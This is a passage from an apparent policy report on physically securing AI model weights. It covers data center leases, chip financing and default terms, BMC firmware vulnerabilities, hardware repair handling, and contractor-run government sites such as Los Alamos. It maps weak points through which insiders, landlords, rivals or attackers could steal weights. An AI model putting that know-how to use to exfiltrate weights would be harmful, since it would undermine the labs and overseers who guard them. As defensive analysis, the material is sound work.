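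A build-to-suit developer, which works to one tenant's specification, may stop at the shell or fit out the halls completely.

Under a triple-net lease, like Hut 8's at Beacon Point, the tenant pays for upkeep as well as rent. The tenant usually arranges most of the work, but some landlords hire the maintenance firm themselves and bill the tenant. For a laboratory guarding model weights, the hiring matters more than the payment, because whoever hires the technicians decides how to vet them.

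The table shows common patterns, which any lease can change.

| | Finished hall | Powered shell | Build-to-suit, fully fitted, with a triple-net lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The landlord's | The landlord's outside, the tenant's inside | The tenant's |
| Guards | Usually the landlord's | The tenant's inside the building; the landlord may keep the outer gate | The tenant's, if it manages the building |
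| Backup power and cooling | The landlord installs and maintains them | The tenant installs and maintains them | The developer installs them; the tenant pays for upkeep and usually arranges it |

The landlord still has some reasons to enter, because it usually remains responsible for the roof and structure and keeps a right to inspect them. Tenants and landlords therefore argue over notice and escorts, as they do in leased halls. On a campus with several buildings, the landlord may also run the substation and the gate.

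### Features to settle before construction

Computers give off faint radio signals, and an attacker with a receiver nearby may be able to extract secrets from those signals. To block them, builders line the whole room with metal, including under the floor, and protect every opening. Doors get metal seals, air passes through honeycomb vents with holes too narrow for the radio waves, electricity goes through filters, and network lines come in as glass fiber. In a liquid-cooled hall, each metal coolant pipe has to be joined to the lining where it passes through. Adding this to a working hall would mean lifting the racks off the floor and cutting their coolant pipes.

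Such signals are more likely to reveal an encryption key than a whole model, so a laboratory might shield only the room with its encryption-key devices. That is much cheaper, but it leaves the servers that receive the keys unshielded.

An entry lock is a small chamber with two doors that never open together, so people must pass through one at a time. It needs floor space that a finished corridor may not have. A rack of current AI servers weighs more than a ton and won't fit through the lock, so the building also needs a guarded entrance for equipment, ideally leading to a room where staff can inspect new machines.

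The designer can also divide the building into zones. Pumps, heat exchangers and power units can go in service corridors beside the hall, so cooling engineers and electricians do most of their work away from the servers. The tenant can ask for its own network room, where no one else can reach the hardware that limits outgoing data. The SL5 draft includes construction rules for the most sensitive sites.

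These features probably add little to the total bill. The Beacon Point lease works out to about $1.9 million per megawatt a year, while 22V Research (2026) puts recent deals for Nvidia's latest machines at Nscale and Lambda at about $16 million. If stronger walls and extra rooms raised the rent by a fifth, the cost of the running cluster would rise by just over 2%.

Delay costs much more. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said in October 2026 that at current prices new computing capacity pays for itself in less than a year, according to IBTimes UK. By that measure, a three-month delay to install shielding would cost more than a quarter of the machines' price. A laboratory short of computing therefore has a strong reason to accept the developer's standard design.

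The choice lasts a long time. Anthropic's registration statement describes a strategy "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (quoted in Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Some of its power and data center agreements run for 20 years, while its leases on Google's TPU accelerators run for five, so one building could house four generations of chips. Each replacement would bring in new installers and send out a hall full of used machines, some with drives that had held model weights.

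### The Fluidstack sites

In November 2025 Anthropic announced it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure with Fluidstack, a cloud company that also develops data centers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies five sites, with 1,428 megawatts of computing power and about $15.2 billion of construction debt.

At each site, a company created for the project borrows the money, builds the data center and owns it. Fluidstack rents the finished building, and Anthropic rents from Fluidstack. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, which all began as bitcoin miners, sponsor one project each. Joint ventures that include Fluidstack sponsor the other two, at Abernathy and Meridian Arc. Fluidstack therefore has a stake in its own landlord at those two sites, which have about 42% of the capacity.

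The chips belong to a separate company, AI XPV Platform, which was also created for the deal. It borrows from investors led by funds of the American firm Apollo, buys racks of TPUs from Broadcom, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rights to the machines and the hall therefore come from separate contracts with different companies.

The lenders release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as racks arrive. Installers may still be working in a building after its first racks start running models.

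Epoch AI reports that Anthropic pays Fluidstack for "deployment and operating services". Global Data Center Hub reports that the registration statement names Fluidstack USA I Inc. as a provider of data center development and operations services. Neither description makes clear whether Fluidstack runs the building, the machines, or both. A firm needs physical access to racks to deploy them, but it doesn't need to have the BMC passwords afterwards. The companies haven't said publicly who holds them.

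Anthropic does control some of the software above that level. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that decides which of its jobs run on which chips across several providers. Someone with access to the BMCs could still bypass that control.

Anthropic may not have written the specification for all of these buildings. TeraWulf announced Fluidstack's first lease at Lake Mariner, in western New York, in August 2025, three months before Anthropic announced its plan. Unless Anthropic was already involved without saying so, the design would have followed the requirements of Fluidstack, or of Google, whose chips the building was meant to hold.

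Google has an unusual number of roles at Lake Mariner. It designs the accelerators, guarantees the rent and has rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the project's sponsor. It also invests in Anthropic, is one of Anthropic's largest cloud providers and develops the competing Gemini models.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic calls its broader approach Anthropic Direct. According to Global Data Center Hub and IBTimes UK's summary of the amended filing, the company leases chips directly and hosts them in dedicated facilities "operated on its behalf". Forlini reports that outside partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers. The first facility began operating in 2026.

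This description comes from Anthropic's own *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its share sale. Its cover includes the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic has reason to be careful. But the passage explains a financial strategy to investors, who have little need to know who is allowed to open a server.

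Anthropic decides where the sites are and which chips go into them, and in that sense press coverage has accurately described the plan as Anthropic setting up its own data centers. But Anthropic doesn't own the buildings or the chips, and other companies' employees run at least the buildings.

The main security gain would be control over the operating rules. A public cloud customer accepts the provider's rules, but a contractor that runs a site for one laboratory can follow that laboratory's. Anthropic could approve each technician, set the BMC passwords itself, choose when to update firmware, and replace the contractor without moving the chips. Whether Anthropic's contracts include any of these rights isn't public.

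One aim of the plan is to depend less on competitors. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "gain insight" into its business and computing needs and use it in their own strategies. Dedicated sites reduce this exposure to Amazon and Microsoft. They reduce exposure to Google less, at least where the chips are TPUs, because Google presumably still writes much of the TPU firmware.

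Anthropic's access to its machines is also more secure. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom equipment leases except on a default, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report from September 2026. SpaceX, by contrast, can end its agreements on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire. But the leases bind Anthropic too. If it lost confidence in the people running the site, it couldn't return the racks for that reason and could only try to change the operator.

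### Theseus Infrastructure

In August 2026 Anthropic announced more dedicated sites with two investors. Macquarie (2026) describes Theseus Infrastructure as a platform to "develop, operate and lease" data centers to Anthropic under long-term agreements, at first mainly in the United States. Funds managed by Macquarie Asset Management, part of an Australian financial group, will own the platform together with GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, and the two will provide most of the equity for each project.

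Under this plan the landlord also operates the building. Theseus would presumably hire the guards and the cooling and electrical crews, or choose the firm that does. The announcement covers "data center infrastructure", which normally means buildings, power and cooling, so Anthropic or another contractor may run the servers. A tenant that wants to control who enters the building would therefore need that right in its lease.

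Each facility will be "purpose-built to support Anthropic's growing capacity needs". The wording shows that Anthropic can influence the design, but it refers only to capacity. The partners gave no sites, budget, power figures or timetable (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*). Anthropic can still ask for shielding and separate zones at any site where work hasn't begun.

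Dina describes the sites as dedicated to Anthropic alone. Macquarie calls Anthropic the "anchor tenant", which normally means the main tenant but not necessarily the only one. A second tenant on the same site would bring back some of the problems of shared buildings, such as a shared loading area and guards who work for more than one customer.

The public may learn less about Theseus than about the Fluidstack sites. Cape Fear Advisors notes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the companies that sell computing to Anthropic disclose the deals in their own filings. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 are listed in the United States and must file their most important leases, but Theseus is private. Anthropic began trading publicly in November 2026 and must file its own material contracts, though it can redact sensitive terms, as CoreWeave and Applied Digital did.

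### Foreign investors as owners of the building

Owning a share of a building doesn't automatically give an investor physical access to it. An investor such as GIC normally receives reports and plans, has a say in who manages the property, and can sell its stake. The plans could be useful to a spy, because they may show the doors, cable routes and camera positions. Someone could steal them from the investor's offices, which may be less well guarded than the data center.

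A foreign government could also press an investor to choose a particular building manager or security firm. However, Singapore and Australia are close security partners of the United States, and both investors have a commercial interest in keeping their tenant. The announcement also doesn't identify the investors in Macquarie's funds. Investment funds typically pool money from pension funds, insurers and other institutions.

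CFIUS, a US government committee, reviews foreign investments for security risks. It can require a foreign owner to stay out of sensitive rooms or give up access to certain information. But it generally can't review a foreign investor that constructs a new building without buying an existing American business, unless the land is near a military base or another sensitive site. Australian investors may qualify for exemptions from some CFIUS rules, while Singaporean investors don't. The partners haven't said whether CFIUS has reviewed Theseus.

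A laboratory could write similar protections into the lease. The owner would get no detailed plans of the halls and make no unescorted visits, and the tenant would have to approve the building manager and any buyer. CoreWeave, for example, has a limited veto over a sale of Applied Digital's building.

### Hyperion and Abilene

Investors also own most of Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, but Meta runs it. In October 2025 Meta announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm, would own 80% of the joint venture building the campus. Meta kept the other 20% and agreed to manage construction and the finished property. It leases all the buildings for an initial four years, with options to extend.

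Blue Owl's funds can therefore own most of a campus while Meta decides who guards it and who maintains the cooling. Meta has run its own data centers for more than a decade and already has the staff to do so. Anthropic has far less experience and would have to hire such a team before taking on the same role at a Theseus site.

The short lease lets Meta leave, but Meta agreed to compensate the investors, up to a limit, if it does so during the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value. It would also have to remove its machines in an orderly way, which is easier for a company moving by choice than for one in financial trouble.

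OpenAI uses a campus in Abilene, Texas, through a longer chain of companies. Crusoe, a data center developer, built it to suit Oracle, with money from Blue Owl and other investors. Oracle leases the buildings, installs Nvidia servers and rents the computing capacity to OpenAI. OpenAI could influence the design only through its agreements with the other companies. Oracle's employees or contractors repair the servers, much as they would on Oracle's public cloud.

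| Arrangement | Building owner | Chip owner | Facility operator | Machine operator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf's project companies | AI XPV Platform, which leases the chips to Anthropic | TeraWulf or Fluidstack, depending on their lease | Fluidstack at least for deployment; the rest is not public | Epoch AI's account of the financing |
| Other Anthropic Direct sites | Outside partners | Companies that lease chips to Anthropic | Outside partners | Not public | Anthropic's filing, as the press reports it |
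| Theseus | Macquarie-managed funds and GIC | Not public | Theseus | Not public | The partners' announcement |
| Hyperion | Blue Owl's funds (80%) and Meta (20%) | Presumably Meta | Meta | Presumably Meta | Meta's announcement; the machine columns are inference |
| Abilene | Crusoe, Blue Owl and other investors | Oracle | Crusoe, probably | Oracle | Company statements and press reports |

### If Fluidstack stops paying the rent

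Lenders prefer tenants with long records of steady income, which young companies such as Fluidstack and Anthropic don't have. Google, which benefits when more customers use its chips, has therefore guaranteed rent at buildings that other companies own. Dina puts Google's guarantees at $44 billion in total.

Under the guarantee at Lake Mariner, if Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or end the lease by paying a sum that goes toward the project's debt. Epoch AI reports these terms and adds that the arrangements differ from site to site. Google's protection for each building takes effect when the lease on that building begins.

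Fluidstack could default even if Anthropic had paid all its bills on time. If Google then assumed the lease, it would become the tenant of the halls and could probably decide whether Fluidstack's staff stayed. The racks would still belong to AI XPV Platform and be on lease to Anthropic, and the takeover alone wouldn't give Google any passwords or storage keys. But Google, a rival AI developer, would control entry to rooms where Anthropic's weights were in use.

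Google would have good reasons not to abuse this position. It holds a stake in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic already runs models on Google's cloud, so it trusts Google's staff and firmware to some extent. The takeover would be a bigger change for a laboratory that had chosen a dedicated site to keep its weights away from Google.

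If Google paid to end the lease instead, Fluidstack would lose its right to the halls, and Anthropic might lose its right too. Tenants in Anthropic's position often ask the building's owner for a recognition agreement, a promise to honor their lease if the company in between loses its own. Whether Anthropic has one at Lake Mariner isn't public. Without one, Anthropic would have to make a new deal with TeraWulf or move the racks, in which case movers would handle machines that had recently held model weights.

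The building could also get a new owner if TeraWulf's project companies failed to repay their $3.2 billion of debt. The lenders hold the facilities as collateral and could take them over or sell them, so the laboratory might get a landlord that neither it nor Fluidstack had chosen.

### If Anthropic stops paying for the chips

If Anthropic itself defaulted, it could lose the machines. Under the $34.5 billion financing of the first TPU racks, Broadcom could then take over Anthropic's lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds would go to the lenders, and Broadcom would cover any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

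In a similar second deal, worth $63 billion, a new company will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom pays the difference between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the lenders' recovery to 72.5%, and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion.

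Broadcom and the lenders would both want a quick sale at a high price. Racks are worth more if they are already installed, cooled and connected, so a buyer might take them over in place. The drives might then pass to the new user still inside the racks.

This is more serious because the likely buyers include Google and other rivals of Anthropic. Andrew Giudici of KBRA, a ratings agency, warned that TPUs are harder to re-lease than Nvidia's processors because fewer companies can use them.

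Anthropic accepted these rights in exchange for lower interest rates. Investors charge 5.75% on the largest part of the first financing, which Broadcom supports, and 8.5% on a smaller part that it doesn't. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. Broadcom's support explains only some of that difference, because the lenders charging the lower rate also have the first claim on any money recovered.

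In an American bankruptcy, an automatic stay normally prevents creditors from seizing equipment until a court allows it. This would give Anthropic's remaining staff some time to shut the machines down. After that, only the drives could still hold weights. If Anthropic encrypts the drives and holds the keys itself, it can make the data unreadable remotely by deleting the keys.

Anthropic would have to prepare for this before it ran into trouble. It would need a way to cut the power without relying on an unpaid contractor, a list of every place that holds a copy of the keys, and the right to enter the halls and remove drives after a default. Missing drives and idle racks would lower the price creditors could get, so a laboratory has to negotiate that right with the chip owner and the lenders while it still has the money to bargain.

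## Who else is trusted on a campus the lab owns and runs?

A company that owns its campus and chips has no intermediary that could lose the data halls by failing to pay rent. If it also employs the people who run the machines, it decides who gets a badge, sets the BMC passwords and controls the management plane. Among developers of frontier models, SpaceX, Meta and Google come closest to this, but all three also use buildings or machines that belong to others.

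### How much SpaceX, Meta and Google own

SpaceX trains its Grok models at a group of data centers called Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an amended registration statement for its share sale, the company owns its data centers and the power equipment that serves them.

The first building at the best-known self-operated AI site had an outside landlord for almost two years. xAI initially leased the building, a former appliance factory, according to *Former Electrolux facility to house one of the world's largest supercomputers* (Ritter and Kirk, 2025). It had run a data center there since June 2024, according to CoStar News. A SpaceX subsidiary bought the building and its 217 acres for $185 million in May 2026, according to Phoenix Investors (2026), an affiliate of the seller.

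Anthropic now uses all of that building's capacity, according to Epoch AI, so Colossus II matters more to Grok. xAI bought a million-square-foot property in Memphis in March 2025, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's xAI buys new property in Memphis amid supercomputer expansion* (2025). In December it bought a building in Southaven next to Colossus II, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025).

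SpaceX leases some of its chips. A fund run by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners arranged to buy $5.4 billion of computing equipment, including Nvidia GPUs, and lease it to an xAI subsidiary, according to tEDmag's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*. Nvidia is a leading investor in the fund. Fortune (2026) reports three Valor deals worth about $20 billion in total, and Valor's head, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. The first lease is triple-net, so SpaceX normally has to maintain the machines itself.

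Meta has mostly built and kept its own sites. At the end of 2025, its buildings (including offices) had cost $55.6 billion and its servers and network equipment had cost $98 billion, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. It held only $8.2 billion of assets under finance leases, the kind of lease closest to a purchase.

Meta's newer campuses follow the Hyperion model, in which investors own most of the site. In El Paso, Texas, funds managed by BlackRock will own 80% of a $14 billion campus. Meta is contributing the land and the unfinished buildings, and will lease the whole site back. In March 2026 Meta had about $183 billion of obligations under leases that had not yet begun, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its quarterly accounts. These leases run for up to 30 years and cover data centers, network infrastructure and colocation space,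 where a landlord may control physical access.

Google says it designs and builds its own data centers, but it also keeps some servers in other companies' buildings, where it installs its own biometric readers, cameras and metal detectors, separate from the landlord's. Google also has a deal to buy computing from SpaceX, according to *Inside the real estate supporting SpaceX’s growth ambitions* (Boswell, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026).

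How many of the people working in these companies' halls are employees, and how many are contractors, isn't public.

### Who the owner can remove, watch or only choose

| Party | Why the owner still relies on it | What owning the site allows |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator vendor | It signs the only firmware the chip will run | Choose, unless the owner designs its own chips |
| Server maker | It builds the boards and supplies their firmware | Choose, or replace its designs with the owner's |
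| BMC software supplier | Its code runs beneath the operating system | Choose, usually only by picking a different server |
| Repair and returns firms | They handle boards that may hold passwords | Remove or watch on site, but not after a part has left |
| Construction contractors | They install the walls, cables and locks | Watch, and remove when building ends |
| Cooling contractors | They work on pipes that reach the racks | Watch, or replace with employees |
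| Power utility | It can cut the supply and measure consumption | Remove, if the owner generates its own power |

The accelerator vendor is the hardest trusted party to remove because its chips run only firmware it has signed. The vendor signs a short fingerprint of each firmware file with a private key, and the factory builds the means of checking that signature into the chip. This prevents both intruders and the chip's owner from loading their own firmware.

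SpaceX can delay an Nvidia update, test it first on machines that hold no weights, and keep Nvidia's engineers off its network. But if Nvidia signed a malicious file, the chip would accept it, and attestation would correctly show that the firmware came from Nvidia. SpaceX plans to make chips with Tesla and Intel, but it still expects to buy a significant portion of its computing hardware from outside suppliers.

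Google has gone furthest in removing suppliers. It designs its own TPUs, server boards, network equipment and a security chip called Titan that lets it recognize its own machines. It still buys components, and says it vets the vendors and works with them to audit the parts. This is Google's own description, and a smaller buyer might not get the same cooperation from vendors.

Contractors are easier to control, but there are many of them. More than 3,700 construction workers were on the Hyperion site in Louisiana, with plans for 5,000, according to Fortune (2026). Meta expects the finished campus to support just over 500 operational jobs. A fence and separate entrances can keep builders out of working halls, but workers lay the cables before there is anything to guard, so someone has to inspect their work afterward.

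SpaceX has had less time for that than most. It converts existing industrial buildings, and brought the first cluster online in 122 days at Colossus and 91 days at Colossus II. SpaceX says a new 100-megawatt data center normally takes about two years. Metal shielding and separate service corridors are also harder to add to a converted factory than to a building designed for them.

The power utility is the only outside party that SpaceX has nearly stopped depending on. Colossus II can run entirely on a gas plant that SpaceX built, while the first Colossus site buys grid power when it is available and otherwise uses its own generators and batteries. Hyperion, by contrast, will depend on the utility Entergy, which planned three gas plants nearby. Generating its own power protects SpaceX's uptime more than its model weights, since a utility can see roughly when a training run starts but has no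 connection to the servers.

An owner can also bring in new parties. SpaceX intends to sell spare capacity to a limited number of outside customers. If those customers rent bare-metal servers at the site where it trains Grok, SpaceX will have to protect its own weights from tenants with administrator rights on nearby machines.

### A failed accelerator, from rack to replacement

Hardware fails often at this scale. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, and faults in the GPUs or their memory caused about half of them. At that rate, a campus with 200,000 GPUs would have about 50 such faults a day, though a restart would clear some of them.

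Suppose one GPU in an eight-GPU server on a lab-owned campus starts reporting memory errors during a training run. The scheduler takes the server out of use, and the job resumes from the last checkpoint on a spare server. A technician runs diagnostics, and the manufacturer may ask for the log files. A full copy of the GPU's memory would contain part of the model, so the lab should send only error records.

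The technician then shuts the server down and removes the failed GPU. The GPU's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so the chip leaves the hall with only its firmware and serial number. The drives stay in the rack. Until the repair is finished, the owner also keeps the server off the list of machines that may receive decryption keys.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) on a server board has a storage chip that keeps its contents without power and may hold passwords, network addresses and logs. If the board is dead, nobody can run the erase command, so the owner has to remove the chip or destroy the board. Changing the BMC password on every other machine that uses the same one would also help.

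Manufacturers usually want a failed part back before they honor a warranty. An owner can shred the part instead and buy another, but a current GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars. If the part belongs to a leasing company such as Valor's fund, SpaceX would presumably also have to replace what it shredded. When such a lease ends, the lessee may have to return thousands of complete servers at once, including their BMCs and drives.

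The replacement may be new or a repaired part that another customer used. The owner can check the serial number against the shipping record, inspect the board, and install it on an isolated network. There, technicians set a new BMC password, rewrite the firmware from a clean copy, and check the GPU's certificate. These steps would expose a counterfeit GPU or altered firmware but could miss an extra component soldered to the board. The server should receive keys again only after a period of testing.

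On its own campus, the company can give all this work to its employees, or escort a visiting engineer if the warranty requires one. It can't watch what happens in the manufacturer's repair center.

### The BMC flaw that attackers used in 2025

A flaw in MegaRAC SPx, BMC software that the American company AMI supplies to server makers, let an attacker get past the BMC's login check remotely. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, received a severity score of 10 out of 10. Eclypsium, which found it, lists AMD, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the manufacturers that use the software. Elon Musk said in 2024 that Supermicro was assembling some of the racks for Colossus, but there is no public evidence that those servers ran an affected version.

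Eclypsium disclosed the flaw on March 11, 2025 (Censys, *July 2 Advisory*). On June 25, CISA (2025) added it to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, but did not name any victims. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. US federal agencies had until July 16 to apply the manufacturer's fix or stop using the product (NIST's official record, *CVE-2024-54085*).

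A fix for software like AMI's MegaRAC has to pass through several companies. AMI corrects its code, each server maker adapts and tests the correction for its own models, and whoever runs the machines installs it. Some companies were still waiting for complete patches when CISA warned that a MegaRAC flaw was being exploited, 15 weeks after the flaw was disclosed, according to GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*, a repost of a press report.

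Owning the campus changes only the last step, applying the fix. The server would have the same flaw whether SpaceX or a neocloud had bought it, and an owner can't install a patch that the server maker hasn't released. Without a cloud provider, the owner has to find out which of its servers contain the software, take them out of use in batches, install the update and confirm that it worked. The federal deadline did not bind private companies, and a laboratory in the middle of a training run has a reason to delay the update.

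The owner can still act while it waits, for example by immediately restricting the BMC network to a few administrators. A tenant would have to ask its provider to do this and trust the answer, and might not know that its servers were affected.

A large owner can also replace the supplier's software. Facebook, now Meta, released its own open-source BMC software, OpenBMC, in 2015. A company that runs its own code on its own boards no longer depends on AMI, but its engineers have to write the patches.

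### New operations teams and experienced providers

The case for ownership is that fewer parties could leak the weights. A laboratory that rents whole servers in a leased hall may rely on seven organizations. On its own campus, it no longer relies on the cloud company or the landlord, the two whose staff are on site every day.

A laboratory that runs its own campus still needs people to guard the doors, replace the boards and hold the administrator accounts, and a campus the size of Hyperion needs hundreds of them. The laboratory can vet them to its own standard and dismiss them, which it can't do with a provider's staff, but any of them could still be bribed or make a mistake. SpaceX tells investors that its industries face persistent "internal and external threat actors", some of them linked to foreign states.

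Experienced cloud providers have spent years limiting what their own staff can do, as AWS did with Nitro. Google describes hardware enclaves that help isolate data from its own administrative privileges. A lab that buys standard Nvidia servers starts without such a barrier and would have to build one while learning to run the site.

The public evidence on which side is right is indirect, because there is no public comparison of break-ins at self-operated and provider-operated AI sites. The mistakes that Nanos and colleagues found at neoclouds support the worry about new teams. Renting out servers is those companies' main business, so a laboratory doing it for the first time could easily make similar mistakes. On the other side, Microsoft is among the most experienced operators in the world, and it still lost a signing key to Storm-0558. A mistake at a laboratory's own campus would expose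 that laboratory's models, but not every other customer of a cloud.

The objection about inexperience hardly applies to Google or Meta. It applies more to SpaceX, whose AI business has operated Colossus for little more than two years. SpaceX as a whole has relevant experience, since it holds government contracts that can require security clearances for its facilities, and it must meet the US military's cybersecurity certification rules. It isn't public whether either set of rules covers Colossus.

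For a laboratory with no operations staff, such as Anthropic, moving straight from a good hyperscaler to its own campus would probably increase the risk of theft by anyone other than the hyperscaler at first. The laboratory could reduce that risk by hiring experienced operators and keeping its most valuable weights off the new site for the first few months. During that time, the machines could run models whose weights are already public, which would earn some money while the team practiced replacing boards and patching BMCs.

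## What do government-owned sites run by contractors show?

An AI laboratory that owns its campus can pay someone else to run it. The US government has done this with nuclear plants and weapons laboratories since the Second World War, under an arrangement called government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO). OpenAI has put a model's weights on a government supercomputer at one of these sites, Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Unlike private data centers, GOCO sites have a long public record of security failures and penalties.

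### From Hanford to Los Alamos

The wartime atomic bomb program needed uranium and plutonium on an industrial scale, but the US Army had nobody who could run the plants, so it paid for them and hired contractors to operate them. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California ran Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. DuPont, which critics had accused of profiteering in the First World War, asked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government accepted liability for accidents that no insurer would have covered.

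The arrangement continued after the war. The Department of Energy now oversees 17 national laboratories, and its own employees run only one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Contractors run the rest under "management and operating" contracts. US procurement rules define these as agreements to operate, on the government's behalf, a government-owned or government-controlled establishment that works mainly on an agency's major programs.

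The contractor at Los Alamos is Triad National Security, a company owned by the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the research organization Battelle. It runs the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons.

| Function | Who performs it at Los Alamos |
|---|---|
| Owning the land, buildings and computers | The US government |
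| Employing the staff, about 18,000 people | Triad |
| Granting security clearances | The Department of Energy, at Triad's request |
| Inspecting | NNSA staff based at the site, a separate inspection office in the Department, and its Inspector General |
| Setting and withholding the fee | The NNSA, after grading Triad's work each year |

The government reimburses Triad's allowable costs and pays a fee, part of which depends on the annual grade. The government can cut the fee sharply, as it did after a waste drum that Los Alamos had packed wrongly burst in an underground store in 2014 and released radioactive material. The NNSA paid the contractor at the time, Los Alamos National Security, about $6 million of a possible $63 million for that year. The Department can also fine contractors for mishandling classified information.

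Triad replaced that contractor in 2018, but most of the staff stayed and changed employers. The government can therefore dismiss a site's management without losing the people who know how to run its machines. An AI laboratory that split from its cloud company would normally lose both the management and the staff.

### OpenAI's weights on Venado

OpenAI announced an agreement with the national laboratories in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft to put an OpenAI reasoning model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with Nvidia chips. Researchers at Los Alamos and the two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

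An OpenAI representative brought the weights of a model called o3 to Los Alamos that May in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. A two-terabyte model fits on a few drives, and carrying them by hand avoids sending the file over a network. Outsiders can learn little from the security on that trip about how Los Alamos has guarded the weights since.

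Venado now runs on a classified network with no connection to the internet, but accounts differ on when it moved there. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published in May, describes the move as under way, while Vox dates it to August. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the machine was running o3 after moving "earlier this year". If Vox's date is right, the model spent its first months on a less restricted network, where researchers used it for a wide range of science.

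| | Who holds it on Venado | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Building and machine | The US government, with Triad's staff on site | The laboratory's own description |
| Firmware | Nvidia and HPE, which built the machine, supply it. Los Alamos presumably decides what to install. | Inference from normal practice |
| Management plane | Presumably Triad's supercomputing staff | Inference from Triad's role as operator |
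| Encryption keys for the weights | Unknown | Not public |
| Review of how researchers use the model | OpenAI's cleared researchers take part | OpenAI's statement |

OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security and advice on AI safety from researchers with security clearances. It isn't public whether those researchers can veto a project, log in to Venado or inspect its access records. The public descriptions don't mention any way for OpenAI to withdraw the model. Without a network connection to Venado, OpenAI would have to ask Los Alamos to delete the weights.

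Several facts reduced the risk OpenAI took by putting o3's weights on Venado. OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April 2025, so the model was already on sale. By the August announcement, OpenAI had also released a successor, GPT-5, which would presumably have needed a separate delivery. Venado has only 2,560 Nvidia chips that combine a CPU with a GPU, while the largest private sites have hundreds of thousands of GPUs. It can run a frontier model but is far too small to train a current one.

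### Arrangements since Venado

OpenAI used a different arrangement for the Pentagon. Under the agreement, announced in early 2026, it supplies models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and keeps cleared employees involved, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026). OpenAI argued that this arrangement made its limits on military use easier to enforce. By the same reasoning, its limits on the use of o3 at Los Alamos are harder to enforce, because another organization runs the machine.

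According to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*, the lab's separate copy of ChatGPT for sensitive but unclassified questions runs in Microsoft's cloud. A national laboratory can therefore use a model without controlling its weights.

Anthropic has also worked with the government on classified systems. A US official said its Mythos model found weaknesses in them, according to AP's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, attributing this to the head of the National Security Agency. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment, and where the model ran is not public. If Warner's secondhand account is accurate, an air-gapped government network may protect model weights less well than it sounds, though an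 intruder would still need a way into the network and a way to carry the weights out.

More AI companies have since joined the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's program to speed up science with AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker AMD together pledged more than $1 billion in October 2026, according to iXBT's *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). The program's computing platform uses both laboratory clusters and commercial clouds, so a company can take part without placing its model weights on a government machine.

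Los Alamos will have more computing capacity for such models. It plans two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science, which HPE will build with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to NNSA (2026). It isn't public whether either will hold a private company's model weights.

### Private data centers on federal land

The Department of Energy also leases land to private data center developers. These projects share some sites with the old nuclear program, but they are not GOCO facilities because the government owns only the land.

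In April 2025 the Department asked companies for ideas about building at 16 sites. In July it chose the first four: Paducah in Kentucky, Savannah River in South Carolina, Oak Ridge, and Idaho National Laboratory. Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the model as a commercial arrangement in which the private operator might pay rent and give the local national laboratory some computing capacity (The Colorado Sun, 2025).

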